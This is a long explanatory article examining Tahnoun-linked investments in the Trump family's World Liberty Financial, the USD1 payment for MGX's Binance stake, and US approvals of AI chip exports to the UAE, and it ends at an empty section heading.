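# Sheikh Tahnoun's ties to World Liberty Financial and the timing of US approvals of AI chips for the UAE

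## The people, companies and export rules involved

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In January and May 2025, companies tied to him made deals that brought large sums to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company owned in part by President Donald Trump's family. Meanwhile, the US government agreed to let the UAE, including an AI company that Tahnoun controls, buy advanced American chips in quantities it had long refused to allow. Critics accuse the president of allowing the chip sales in exchange for the deals.

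The White House and the cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, deny any connection between the company's deals and the chip approvals. An administration spokeswoman called the May transaction "totally unrelated to any government business", and World Liberty dismissed any link between the January deal and the chips as "100% false" in a statement that Fortune (2026) printed. Lipton, Yaffe-Bellany and colleagues (2025), who interviewed more than 75 people for The New York Times, found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered the May deal in return for chips. They published more than four months before The Wall Street Journal revealed the January deal, so their finding does not cover it. Trump was less categorical than his staff when *60 Minutes* asked him in November 2026 whether foreign investors were buying influence through the company. He said he did not know, according to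 IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence* (2026).

### Sheikh Tahnoun, G42 and MGX

Tahnoun (many sources spell the name "Tahnoon") is a brother of the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He has been national security adviser for years, and by 2023 he had also taken charge of much of the country's sovereign wealth, the money the state invests. Lipton and colleagues put the sum under his control at $1.5 trillion. He oversees several bodies, including the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state fund. An American official negotiating with the UAE over security may therefore face the man who also decides where its money goes and runs the company that wants the chips.

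G42 is an Abu Dhabi group with businesses in AI, cloud computing and genomics. Tahnoun chairs its board and, according to the Times, controls it personally, although state money financed it.

The ownership of MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, is less clear. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, describes it as "owned and controlled" by Tahnoun, but cites press coverage and a company profile, not a register of shareholders. A CNBC article, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), calls it "state-backed". The Times reporters, who looked at MGX more closely, say only that Tahnoun is its chairman and that G42 helped to establish it. On that evidence, MGX is a state-backed company that he chairs, and the claim that he owns it lacks support. The distinction matters legally because the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause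 bars federal office-holders from accepting benefits from foreign states without Congress's consent, and a state-backed company's money falls closer to that ban than a private investor's would.

### World Liberty Financial and Steve Witkoff

Trump and the New York property developer Steve Witkoff announced World Liberty Financial with their sons on a social media stream in September 2024, two months before the presidential election. Bloomberg Government's *Steve Witkoff Has Yet to Divest Trump-Linked Crypto Assets* (2025) lists Donald Jr., Eric and Barron Trump and Zach and Alex Witkoff among the co-founders. The company sells digital tokens, and its prospectus promised the two families large holdings of its own currency and a share of the profits. Trump later reported $526 million in income from its token sales, according to ABC News' *Steve Witkoff earned nearly $107M from Trump-affiliated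 crypto venture, disclosures show* (2026). Trump's three sons and Zach Witkoff operate the company, which by September 2026 had preliminary approval from the Trump administration to operate as a bank.

In March 2025 World Liberty announced USD1, a stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The buyer hands the issuer a dollar and gets a token. The issuer holds the dollar in reserve, so that it can take the token back at the same price, and in the meantime invests the reserve and earns a return on it. At 4% a year, each billion dollars of tokens in circulation would bring in $40 million, but only for as long as the holders do not cash them in. So a new stablecoin needs customers who buy a lot and then sit on it. Zach Witkoff pitched USD1 at "sovereign investors and major institutions", and in May he announced that MGX would use it to pay for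 a $2 billion investment in Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. (The January deal was of another kind: a Tahnoun-backed company agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty itself.)

Steve Witkoff had known Trump for about four decades when they went into this business. He had no background in diplomacy, but in November 2024 Trump picked him as envoy to the Middle East, and his portfolio soon grew to include foreign wars and hostage negotiations. In 2013 and again in 2019, Emirati investors put money into the Park Lane, a New York hotel that Witkoff's company had bought. Marty Edelman, a lawyer who took part in the hotel deal and is close to Witkoff, is now G42's general counsel.

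Federal ethics rules are meant to keep officials out of government matters that could benefit them or their relatives, and much of the argument over Witkoff concerns when he gave up his share of World Liberty. The company announced in May 2025 that he was divesting and had no operational role. A disclosure released that September showed that he still held a financial interest in August, and the White House conceded that he was "still in the process". ABC News found that he made nearly $107 million in 2025 from a holding company affiliated with World Liberty. A White House spokeswoman describes him as "fully divested" only in the ABC article, which is from September 2026 and gives no date for the sale.

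Witkoff was therefore an envoy with a stake in the firm throughout the spring of 2025, when the administration negotiated over the chips. The White House counsel, David Warrington, maintains that Witkoff obeys the ethics rules and stays out of official matters that could affect his financial interests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which printed that statement, also quoted a person close to Witkoff as saying that his children run the company and that he "has nothing to do with it". Having no role in management would not remove the conflict, because the rule also covers benefits to relatives, and his son Zach would have remained one of the company's leaders even after a complete sale.

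### Why the chips need a licence

Companies train and run the most capable AI models on specialised chips designed by American firms, above all Nvidia. The US government treats the best of these chips as sensitive goods because the same hardware can serve a foreign military. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled products and can require an export licence, which is permission to ship such a product to a named foreign buyer.

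Whether exports to a country need a licence depends partly on how the bureau classifies that country. For advanced chips, the bureau requires a licence only for exports to certain groups of countries and to companies with headquarters or parent companies in places such as China. The UAE was in one of those groups until July 2026 because it was on the list of countries of concern for missile technology. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took it off that list but still required a licence for chips bound for the UAE, with exceptions for the government and for companies that Commerce names.

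The July 2026 rule gave G42 *licence-free* access to chips and gave MGX *favourable review*. A buyer with licence-free access can receive chips without a separate application, but must still respect the limits on what it does with them and who else uses them. Under favourable review, the bureau has announced that it is inclined to approve, but the exporter must still apply and wait, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out.

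### Washington's doubts about G42

Tahnoun began asking for chips while Joe Biden was president. Two former officials told the Times that he raised the matter with Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, in a meeting on his yacht. Nvidia was keen to sell, but Biden's national security staff and some intelligence officials were reluctant.

American officials feared that selling chips to G42 could speed up China's work on AI-assisted weapons. The UAE had held joint exercises with the Chinese military, and G42 had built wide-ranging partnerships with Chinese technology companies. The Senate staff report names Huawei, the telecommunications company that helped to build G42's own infrastructure, and the Beijing Genomics Institute, both of which the US government has blacklisted. The chips might be passed on to China, or Chinese users might use an Emirati data centre remotely. Customs checks would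 not detect remote use, because no chip would have to leave the UAE.

The staff report also says that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, once ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. It repeats reports that US intelligence caught G42 providing American technology that improved Chinese missiles. This is the most serious charge against the company, and it rests on a Financial Times article about what Biden-era intelligence officials believed. The article's headline refers to "UAE technology", not American technology, which matters somewhat to an argument about American exports. G42 told the Times that it was "grounded in integrity" and committed to safeguards, audits and coordination with the Americans.

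Alan Estevez, an under secretary of commerce under Biden, recalled warning Tahnoun that he would have to choose between technology ties with Washington and with Beijing. G42 agreed to remove certain Chinese technology from its operations, and in return the Biden administration approved an arrangement with Microsoft that gave G42 a small number of powerful chips, with limits on their use. It is therefore slightly too strong to say, as is common, that Biden refused the UAE. How fully G42 kept its side of the agreement is disputed. The Senate staff, citing a 2024 Bloomberg report, suspect that it moved its Chinese holdings to another Abu Dhabi investment firm to obscure the connection.

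### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a worldwide export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the model weights of the most advanced AI systems (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves). It sorted countries into three tiers. Close partners could buy without limit, countries of concern could buy nothing, and those in between, including the UAE, could buy up to a cap. The rule also revised a scheme for approving data centres in advance, to make exports easier where the Commerce Department saw no security problem.

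The cap was a serious obstacle to Tahnoun's plans. The Senate staff, using a Reuters estimate, write that removing it let the UAE have three or four times as many advanced chips as before.

But the cap never held back a shipment, because companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and Commerce announced on May 13 that it would not enforce it. Dropping the rule removed a future limit, but the older licence requirement that had limited the UAE until then remained. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, controls on chips for China, Russia and "certain Middle Eastern countries" that predated the Diffusion Rule stayed in force.

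### Repeal, framework, licence, shipment

The US government decides whether Nvidia and other companies may sell AI chips to the UAE, but it does not sell or supply the chips itself. News reports tend to treat several government acts as one. Semafor's *UAE royal took stake in Trump family firm, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the US agreed "to sell advanced AI chips" to the UAE, and Good Morning America reports that the administration agreed to "supply" them. There are four separate steps between the Diffusion Rule and a working data centre in Abu Dhabi, and a claim about timing depends on which step it refers to.

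Repealing an export rule changes the terms for every country but does not approve any particular sale. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the repeal, and GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, a year after the department had stopped enforcing it. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that a draft regulation that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world reached review by other agencies before Commerce withdrew it. In July 2026 the under secretary in charge told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement.

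In Abu Dhabi in May 2025, Trump announced a preliminary political agreement between the US and UAE governments covering up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The announcement did not authorize any shipments, and four months later Lipton and colleagues still described the agreement as subject to final approval.

A licence is the first step that allows a specific company to buy chips. G42 received one in November 2025, when the US Commerce Department authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year the framework set aside for G42, and 7% of the UAE's annual total.

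Shipment is the last step, and by then the government's part is mostly over. The seller needs chips to deliver, and the buyer needs a building and the electricity to run them. The UAE plans a five-gigawatt data centre cluster, starting with one gigawatt. A licence for 35,000 chips does not prove that they have all arrived. Problems at the manufacturer can also disrupt supply. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, November 2026) described how trouble at Nvidia threatened to complicate the plans for the Abu Dhabi campus.

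## The $2 billion Binance investment paid in USD1

In the spring of 2025 MGX agreed to pay $2 billion for a minority stake in Binance, and it paid in USD1. The money bought a share of Binance, so the common claim that the UAE invested $2 billion in Trump's company is wrong. World Liberty only supplied the tokens for the payment. It gained the interest on the reserves and the prestige of a very large early customer.

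### How the money moved

Binance and MGX announced the deal on March 12, 2025. Their joint press release, *MGX BACKS BINANCE IN LANDMARK INVESTMENT* (2025), called it the largest investment ever paid in cryptocurrency and specified a stablecoin, but did not name the coin. World Liberty announced USD1, the stablecoin MGX eventually used, 13 days later, on March 25.

On May 1, on a panel with Eric Trump at a cryptocurrency conference in Dubai, Zach Witkoff announced USD1 as "the official stablecoin to close" the investment, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Trump Family Stablecoin Used for MGX’s $2 Billion Binance Investment*. Bloomberg's *Trump-Tied Stablecoin Used for MGX’s $2 Billion Binance Deal* (2025) dates the investment to March, so only the means of payment was new in May.

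MGX had to pay $2 billion to get the tokens. Blockchain records, which show how much each digital wallet holds but usually not who owns it, are consistent with this. One anonymous wallet had received $2 billion of the about $2.1 billion of USD1 in circulation, according to Profit's *Trump-backed USD1 stablecoin powers $2B Binance deal with Abu Dhabi firm* (2025).

It is less clear when MGX passed the tokens to Binance. In early May, *How the Trump family is poised to profit* (Schwartz and Weiss, 2025) reported that Omid Malekan, a professor at Columbia Business School, had suggested Binance might not have received them yet. By July, Binance wallets held about 90% of all USD1, according to blockchain data reviewed by Bloomberg and summarised in CryptoSlate's *Binance allegedly wrote the code for WLFI’s stablecoin USD1*. Any delay would have cost World Liberty nothing, because the tokens stayed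 in circulation.

Some news reports make it easy to misunderstand where the money went. Near the top of their investigation, Lipton and colleagues wrote that one of Tahnoun's firms would "deposit $2 billion into World Liberty Financial", and they explained only much further down that MGX was buying a stake in Binance. DL News also wrote that MGX "had to deposit $2 billion in World Liberty", but it did mention the Binance stake. "Deposit" is defensible because World Liberty owes the dollars back, much as a bank would. But many readers will take a deposit "into" a company to mean a purchase of its shares.

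The Senate Banking Democrats make a related error when they write that the transaction raised World Liberty's market capitalisation from $127 million to over $2.1 billion. Those figures fit the total value of USD1 in circulation, which cryptocurrency traders call its "market capitalisation", since $127 million plus MGX's $2 billion is $2.127 billion. The company itself had already been valued at about $1 billion in January, when the Tahnoun-backed buyer agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of it.

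### What World Liberty earned

The Senate staff, quoting Bloomberg, put the income from the transaction at $80 million a year, or 4% of $2 billion, with about $30 million going to the Trump family. Schwartz and Weiss arrived at the same $80 million but called it an upper bound. World Liberty had not published the makeup of its reserves, and it might have kept much of the money in cash that earned nothing. It might also have agreed to share the interest with Binance, or Binance might have redeemed the tokens within weeks to pay its staff and suppliers.

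Yaffe-Bellany (2026) reported in The New York Times, from the company's financial reports, that World Liberty put most of its reserves into government money-market funds that returned about 4% a year. A spokesperson said the company shares no revenue with any exchange, according to *Trump family's stablecoin wealth fueled by Binance relationship*, a Bloomberg analysis reprinted in the Daily Herald. It does pay BitGo, which looks after its reserves, roughly 0.3% a year. At those rates, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year, leaving World Liberty about $74 million after BitGo's $6 million fee and before other costs.

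It is less clear how long Binance kept the tokens. The Senate staff cite Bloomberg's finding that Binance's wallets still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. Nearly all of this must have been MGX's payment, because very little other USD1 existed. Interest at 4% for the ten weeks between the May announcement and Bloomberg's July 11 report would come to about $15 million, and the family's share would be nearly $6 million.

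After the summer, MGX's tokens become harder to trace, because USD1 tokens are interchangeable and an exchange's wallets contain its customers' coins as well as its own. Jonathan Reiter, a co-founder of the data firm ChainArgos, told Yaffe-Bellany in early 2026 that most of the money "has really always sat within Binance". By then $5 billion of USD1 was in circulation, about 85% of it in Binance accounts. If Binance had cashed in MGX's tokens by then, other buyers had more than replaced them. A full year's income of around $80 million is therefore plausible, but the public evidence does not show that it came from MGX's tokens.

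The family's share is uncertain too. In a letter to MGX and Binance in June 2025, the Democratic senators Warren and Merkley (2025) cited World Liberty's website as showing that an entity affiliated with Trump and his family owned about 60% of the holding company. With that share, the family would receive $48 million of the $80 million. Bloomberg's figure of $30 million implies a share of about 38%. The January sale of 49% of the company, which was still secret when the senators wrote, may explain the lower figure.

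USD1 has since grown well beyond this one payment. The Bloomberg analysis in the Daily Herald estimated that World Liberty would keep about $147 million from the reserves in 2026, assuming a 3.5% return on $4.7 billion, minus BitGo's fee and a small amount for marketing. That estimate covers all USD1, most of which is unrelated to MGX's original purchase.

### MGX's reasons for choosing USD1

MGX told the Times that it had considered several stablecoins and picked USD1 based on their suitability for business, the location and currency of the assets behind them, and their "compliance history". But World Liberty had announced USD1 only five weeks before Witkoff named it in Dubai. MGX may have seen documents that outsiders had not, but it has not explained how such a new coin could have had a compliance history worth comparing. Warren and Merkley asked the two companies which other currencies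 and stablecoins they had considered, and whether they had chosen USD1 to win favour with the president.

World Liberty's lawyers gave the senators another explanation in May 2025. They wrote that without USD1 the companies would have settled in a foreign currency, "most likely UAE dirhams", so the coin had kept a large transaction in dollars. This is hard to reconcile with the March press release, in which MGX and Binance specified a stablecoin before World Liberty had announced one. The two companies may have had a dirham stablecoin in mind, or they may have chosen USD1 before its launch.

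There is some evidence that USD1 was chosen early. CryptoSlate, again summarising Bloomberg, writes that Binance and World Liberty were reportedly discussing a new stablecoin by mid-March. Jordi Alexander, a cryptocurrency executive who helped World Liberty plan the launch, told the Times that investors had committed to buying at least $1 billion of USD1 once it reached the market. The Times did not name those investors, but if only $127 million was in circulation before MGX's purchase, MGX is the most likely source of a commitment that large. An early choice would make World Liberty's story about dirhams easier to believe. It would also make it harder to believe that MGX compared compliance records, since USD1 would not have had one.

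None of this proves a political motive. A start-up desperate for its first big customer may offer good terms, and Malekan thought World Liberty might simply have made Binance the best offer. World Liberty's spokesman has said the company has "zero connection" to the US government and no influence on policy. In April 2025, shortly before the Dubai announcement, he said no investor or partner had ever asked for political favours.

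### Binance's help and Zhao's pardon

Binance had its own reason to please the Trump family. Its founder and majority owner, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to run an adequate anti-money-laundering programme and served four months in prison. On March 13, 2025, the day after the MGX announcement, he denied a report that he was campaigning for a pardon and that the Trump family might invest in his company (McGrath, 2025, *Binance founder ‘CZ’ denies report of Trump investment, pardon campaign*). By late April, people familiar with the matter were telling the Times that he was seeking a pardon. That same week, Zach Witkoff and two other World Liberty founders met him in Abu Dhabi. Zhao later confirmed on a podcast that he had applied, and Trump pardoned him in October.

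Binance also helped build USD1. Three unnamed people told Bloomberg that it wrote the coin's basic code. World Liberty dismissed Bloomberg's report as "factually deficient", but its spokesman told the Times that Binance had provided some of the underlying technology, "but not in exchange for anything". World Liberty thus acknowledges some help, but how much Binance gave and what, if anything, it expected in return remain in dispute. The denial is a little odd, because companies do not usually give technology to a newcomer for nothing. Binance may, however, have wanted another coin on its own blockchain, where World Liberty issued most of the early USD1.

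Binance's decision to keep the tokens is at least as revealing. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, has said that MGX chose USD1 and that Binance gave no preferential treatment, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026). But Binance could have redeemed the tokens and invested the dollars. At an interest rate of 4% a year, it was giving up more than $1.5 million a week. Circle, which issues the rival stablecoin USDC, had paid Binance $60 million up front and agreed to pay a monthly fee for promoting USDC and keeping some in Binance's treasury. World Liberty says it shares no revenue, which would rule out the obvious commercial reason for Binance to hold USD1. Binance may have had other reasons, since an exchange can use a stablecoin to process trades. Some of the tokens may also have passed to customers.

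The relationship grew closer after the pardon. In December 2025 Binance dropped its fees on some USD1 trades and offered customers up to 20% interest on their holdings, and in January it announced a $40 million pool of rewards. World Liberty said it paid for these promotions from a marketing budget. Binance's notice *Hold USD1 to Share 120 Million WLFI Tokens* (2026) shows that the exchange was still rewarding USD1 holders a year after the pardon.

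Zhao's lawyer denies any quid pro quo, and Trump said he had "no idea" who Zhao was but believed the prosecution was unjust. No published evidence shows an agreement between them. Still, a pardon is the president's own decision about one person, and Trump pardoned the majority owner of a company that had helped create the Trump family's stablecoin and then held it.

The government's other favour to Binance, dropping a lawsuit, is weaker evidence because it could well have happened without the USD1 deal. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, dropped the suit on May 29, 2025, four weeks after the Dubai announcement. A Times investigation that December found that the agency had pulled back from 14 of the 23 cryptocurrency cases it inherited, including six against defendants with no known ties to Trump. The agency's Republican commissioners had opposed most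 such cases long before Trump embraced the industry.

The pardon also suggests a possible explanation for the use of USD1 that has nothing to do with chips. Binance had its own motive to encourage it, and MGX may have gone along with its business partner's preference. Critics treat the use of USD1 as an Emirati favour to the president. The two motives could both have played a part, and the available evidence does not show which mattered more.

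### The Circle shareholder's lawsuit

On October 22, 2026, a Circle shareholder named J. Benjamin Greenberg sued Trump, Steve Witkoff, World Liberty and its holding company in federal court. FintecDaily reports that he brought the case in Circle's name, as shareholders sometimes do when they believe someone has harmed their company and its managers will not act. The Korean journalist 채 (2026) reports in *서클 주주가 트럼프를 고소했다…UAE 20억 달러 거래로 USDC가 밀렸다는 주장* that Circle says it neither started nor joined the suit.

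Greenberg claims that both the January purchase of World Liberty shares and the Binance payment violated the Foreign Emoluments Clause. He wants the court to make the defendants give up their gains, pay damages and disclose any other foreign cryptocurrency payments to Trump. In the Binance deal, the alleged benefit to Trump would have to be the reserve income and the boost to the business, not the $2 billion itself.

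Greenberg's harder task is to show that Circle lost anything. The suit claims a loss of up to $82 million a year, about what $2 billion would earn at 4.1% interest. To accept that figure, a court would have to believe that MGX would otherwise have paid in USDC, that Binance would have held it, and that Circle would have kept all the interest. Each is doubtful. MGX could have used USDT, the far larger stablecoin issued by Tether, and Circle gives about half of what USDC earns to Coinbase, another exchange. If World Liberty's lawyers are right that MGX would otherwise have paid in dirhams, Circle lost nothing. Greenberg's best answer is the March press release, which shows that MGX meant to pay in a stablecoin before World Liberty had announced USD1.

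Henderson (2026) reports in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* that the White House and World Liberty deny the accusations, and that World Liberty says it follows all US laws. FintecDaily and 채 described the suit on October 25, three days after it was filed, when it was still unclear whether Circle had suffered any injury.

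## The 49% stake in World Liberty Financial

In January 2025, three and a half months before the Dubai announcement about Binance, another company tied to Tahnoun, Aryam Investment 1, agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty itself for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal made the sale public on January 31, 2026, citing company documents and people familiar with the matter. According to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026), Tahnoun's emissaries reached the deal with Eric Trump, who signed it on January 16, four days before his father's inauguration.

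Two companies called Aryam Investment 1 appeared, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi, about a week after Steve Witkoff visited the UAE in late 2024, according to the Senate Banking Democrats, who cite the Journal's article. Witkoff, whom Trump had recently named as envoy, had gone there to attend a cryptocurrency conference and meet Tahnoun. The timing suggests a possible connection, but it does not show what the two men discussed.

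That price valued World Liberty at about $1.02 billion, only four months after the founders had announced it.

### Where the $500 million went

Aryam was to pay half the price at signing and the other half by mid-July 2025, according to CoinPaprika's *UAE entity bought 49% of Trump family crypto firm for $500 million*. The Journal reported that $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family companies and at least $31 million to companies tied to the Witkoffs. EnterpriseAM's *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture* adds that everything the Trumps did not receive went to companies linked to World Liberty's founders, which would mean that none of the first payment stayed in the business.

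The second payment is reflected in Trump's financial disclosure for 2025, which the government's ethics office released on June 30, 2026. *President Trump’s Crypto Income And How We Track It* (2026), from the liberal advocacy group Center for American Progress, identifies two entries in the disclosure that total $262.5 million. One is $65,625,000 from selling equity in the holding company that owns World Liberty. The other is $196,875,000 from new members' contributions to, and sales of units in, a sister company that owns the stablecoin business.

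That sum exactly matches the reported deal. The Trump family owned 75% of World Liberty before the sale, so its share of the $500 million price was $375 million. Citing the same disclosure, Senator Warren noted in a letter that Trump owns 70% of the family company that held the stake and his relatives own the other 30% (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Trump's 70% of the $375 million is $262.5 million. The match implies that Aryam paid the full price within the year and that about $112 million went to the president's relatives.

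World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, defended the deal as "raising capital", which normally means issuing new shares and spending the proceeds on the business. But if the Journal's account of the first payment is right, the founders took all of it, and the Trumps then took three quarters of the second. That left at most $62.5 million, an eighth of the price, in the company. Wachsman's phrase may match the paperwork, since the disclosure describes part of Trump's income as coming from a "capital contribution". But money passed on to a company's owners does not help the company grow, so in substance the deal was mostly a sale by the founders.

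### What the company confirmed

*How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson confirmed the transaction to Fortune. Wachsman also confirmed the 49% sale to The New York Times. In his statements to the press, he discussed whether the deal was proper but did not give a price or list who received the money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026), which quoted him at length, described the stake as "worth a reported $500 million".

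It is less clear whether Wachsman confirmed Tahnoun's part. EnterpriseAM writes that he confirmed a purchase by entities "backed by" the sheikh, but that wording is the outlet's. He does not name Tahnoun in the statements that Fortune and the Inquirer printed, though he did not dispute the sheikh's involvement. The identification therefore rests mainly on the Journal's documents and unnamed sources.

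The evidence for the price is now much stronger than it was in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) still called the investment "reported" in late November, but Trump's disclosure makes a different figure hard to believe. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Inside Trump’s $1.4 billion crypto empire*, treats the two entries as net proceeds from the sale to Aryam. However, the entries reproduced by the Center for American Progress mention "new member(s)" without naming the buyer, so the link to Aryam is inferred from the amounts. The Witkoffs' $31 million has no comparable confirmation. Steve Witkoff's reported income of nearly $107 million from an affiliated holding company is large enough to include it, but the total does not show where the money came from.

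### G42 executives on the board

With 49%, Aryam became World Liberty's largest shareholder, ahead of the Trump family, and the deal gave it two board seats. According to the Senate Banking Democrats, Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Marty Edelman, its general counsel and Witkoff's associate from the Park Lane hotel deal, joined the board after the investment. Weiss reports that the two lieutenants who signed for Tahnoun's side also held top positions at G42.

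This ties the stake more closely to the chip negotiations than the Binance payment. MGX and G42 share a chairman, but in the January deal senior managers of G42, which wanted American chips, took part in running the president's family business. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, listed himself on LinkedIn as an adviser to World Liberty. The Times reported his double role in September 2025, when it was not yet public that G42's chairman had backed the purchase of almost half of World Liberty.

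In May 2025, Fortune asked Eric Trump whether G42 was an investor. "I'm not going to get to who the investors are," he answered, "but we've got some pretty meaningful investors."

### How the sale stayed hidden

World Liberty is a private company and did not have to announce its shareholders, but its website listed the share owned by the Trump family's holding company. That share was initially 75% and had fallen to 60% by late January 2025. Forbes noticed that it dropped to 40% between June 8 and June 19, according to DailyCoin's *Trump Family Pulls Back from World Liberty Financial, Forbes Reports*. It later settled at 38%. The website did not list a buyer or a price, and Forbes could not determine either one.

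The last figure follows if every owner gave up 49% of his stake. The Trumps would then have kept 51% of their 75%, or 38.25%, which is the percentage Trump's disclosure shows at the end of 2025.

The 60% figure is harder to explain, because the website still showed it in April, months after Eric Trump had signed away 49% of the company. The most likely explanation is that Aryam received its shares in two halves as it paid for them. After the January payment it would have held 24.5%, leaving the Trumps with 56.6%. World Liberty would then have rounded that up to 60%, as it later rounded 38.25% up to 40%. The fall to 40% in June also fits a second payment due by mid-July. This explanation is inferred from the numbers and does not come from the company, and a separate, smaller sale in January could also have produced the 60%. CryptoRank reports that a court-appointed monitor received notice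 of a planned partial sale around that time, which may have been the Aryam deal or another one.

Whatever the reason, the website misled people who relied on it. Warren and Merkley were still citing the 60% figure in June 2025. Forbes's readers would naturally have assumed that the Trumps had just sold a fifth of the company, when the contract was five months old. Even after the Journal's article, Representative Ro Khanna described World Liberty as "majority-owned" by the president's family in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), although the family by then held little more than a third.

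Federal disclosure rules require a president to report once a year on the previous year, so a deal signed in January 2025 did not have to appear until the middle of 2026. The Journal, relying on its sources, reported the deal five months earlier.

### Whether the price made sense

On February 2, 2026, Forbes published "Why The Trump-UAE Crypto Deal Made No Financial Sense—For The Emiratis" by Kyle Khan-Mullins and Zach Everson. The Senate Banking Democrats cite the article to support their claim that the terms were "uniquely favorable" to the Trumps. If Aryam overpaid, the excess looks more like a gift than an investment.

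There are good grounds for suspicion. World Liberty had no products when Aryam agreed to pay, and the deal gave Aryam no rights to the company's own token, WLFI, according to Ledger Insights' *Trump linked crypto venture World Liberty sold 49% stake*. Sales of WLFI had raised about $300 million by January 2025, and a separate agreement entitles the Trumps' company to 75% of the proceeds after expenses. The holding company in which Aryam bought shares for $500 million has rights only to other revenue, and World Liberty had none at the time.

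The stablecoin business may justify the price. Dividing each of Trump's two entries by his 52.5% share of the proceeds (70% of 75%) gives $125 million for the equity in World Liberty's holding company and $375 million for the stablecoin business. On those figures, three quarters of the price was for USD1, which World Liberty had not yet announced in January. The division may, however, reflect how the owners later arranged the companies, not how Aryam valued them when it signed. If Aryam also owns 49% of the stablecoin business, its share of the $147 million that Bloomberg expected World Liberty to keep from USD1's reserves in 2026 would be about $72 million, or 14% of what it paid, and investors in young companies often accept worse prospects.

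Tahnoun chaired MGX, whose $2 billion made up nearly all of USD1's early circulation. He was therefore in a position to raise the value of the stake Aryam had bought, which could make the purchase commercially rational. His position does not show that an independent buyer would have paid the same. The case that Aryam overpaid is strong based on what World Liberty was in January 2025, but much weaker based on what it became, partly through Tahnoun's involvement.

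### Trump's denials and his financial interest

The company and the White House responded within two days of the Journal's article. Wachsman said Trump and Steve Witkoff had no role in the deal and had not been involved in World Liberty since taking office. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said the president's assets were "in a trust managed by his children" and there were no conflicts of interest.

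"I don't know about it," Trump told reporters in the Oval Office on February 2, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). "My sons are handling that — my family is handling it." He guessed that they "get investments from different people". The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment* reports that he also said he had "all I can handle right now" with Iran, Russia and Ukraine.

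*60 Minutes* raised the subject again in November 2026. Trump confirmed that he co-owned World Liberty but said he knew nothing about its UAE-linked investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). The interviewer, Ross Douthat, also asked Trump why his family's cryptocurrency wealth was not the kind of corruption he attacks the Bidens for. IBTimes UK's *Trump Struggles To Explain Why His Crypto Fortune Isn't Corrupt* (2026) reports that Trump stumbled over the answer.

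Donald Trump's February answer could be true of the signing. Eric Trump signed the contract, the sons ran the company, and nothing published so far shows that their father read it or knew who was behind Aryam. The November answer is harder to accept if he meant it literally. Reporters had told him about the investment nine months earlier, and a disclosure filed in his name in June listed $262.5 million in income that matches it. He may have meant only that he did not choose the investors or know them.

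Neither answer addresses Trump's financial interest. The newsletter writer Molly White traces his share of World Liberty through a series of companies to the Donald J. Trump Revocable Trust. The creator of a revocable trust can cancel it and take the assets back. Putting his children in charge of the trust may keep Trump out of daily decisions, but the income is still his, and he reports it as his. The trust is also not a blind trust, in which an independent manager keeps the owner from knowing what he owns. Kelly bases a conclusion about conflicts of interest on who manages the money, but such conflicts depend on who benefits from it.

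### The planned bank

In August 2026, the Journal reported that Tahnoun and co-investors also held 49% of the holding company that World Liberty set up to obtain a bank charter. A few weeks earlier, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that charters national banks, had given preliminary approval to the proposed World Liberty Trust Company, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026).

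Because the percentage is identical, the owners more likely carried their shares over to the new company than made a new purchase, as the headline suggests. The mention of co-investors means that Tahnoun may not own the whole 49% himself. The bank also creates a domestic conflict of interest for the president, because an agency within his own administration would decide on the final charter and then supervise a bank in which a foreign security official and his partners own nearly half.

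### The Foreign Emoluments Clause

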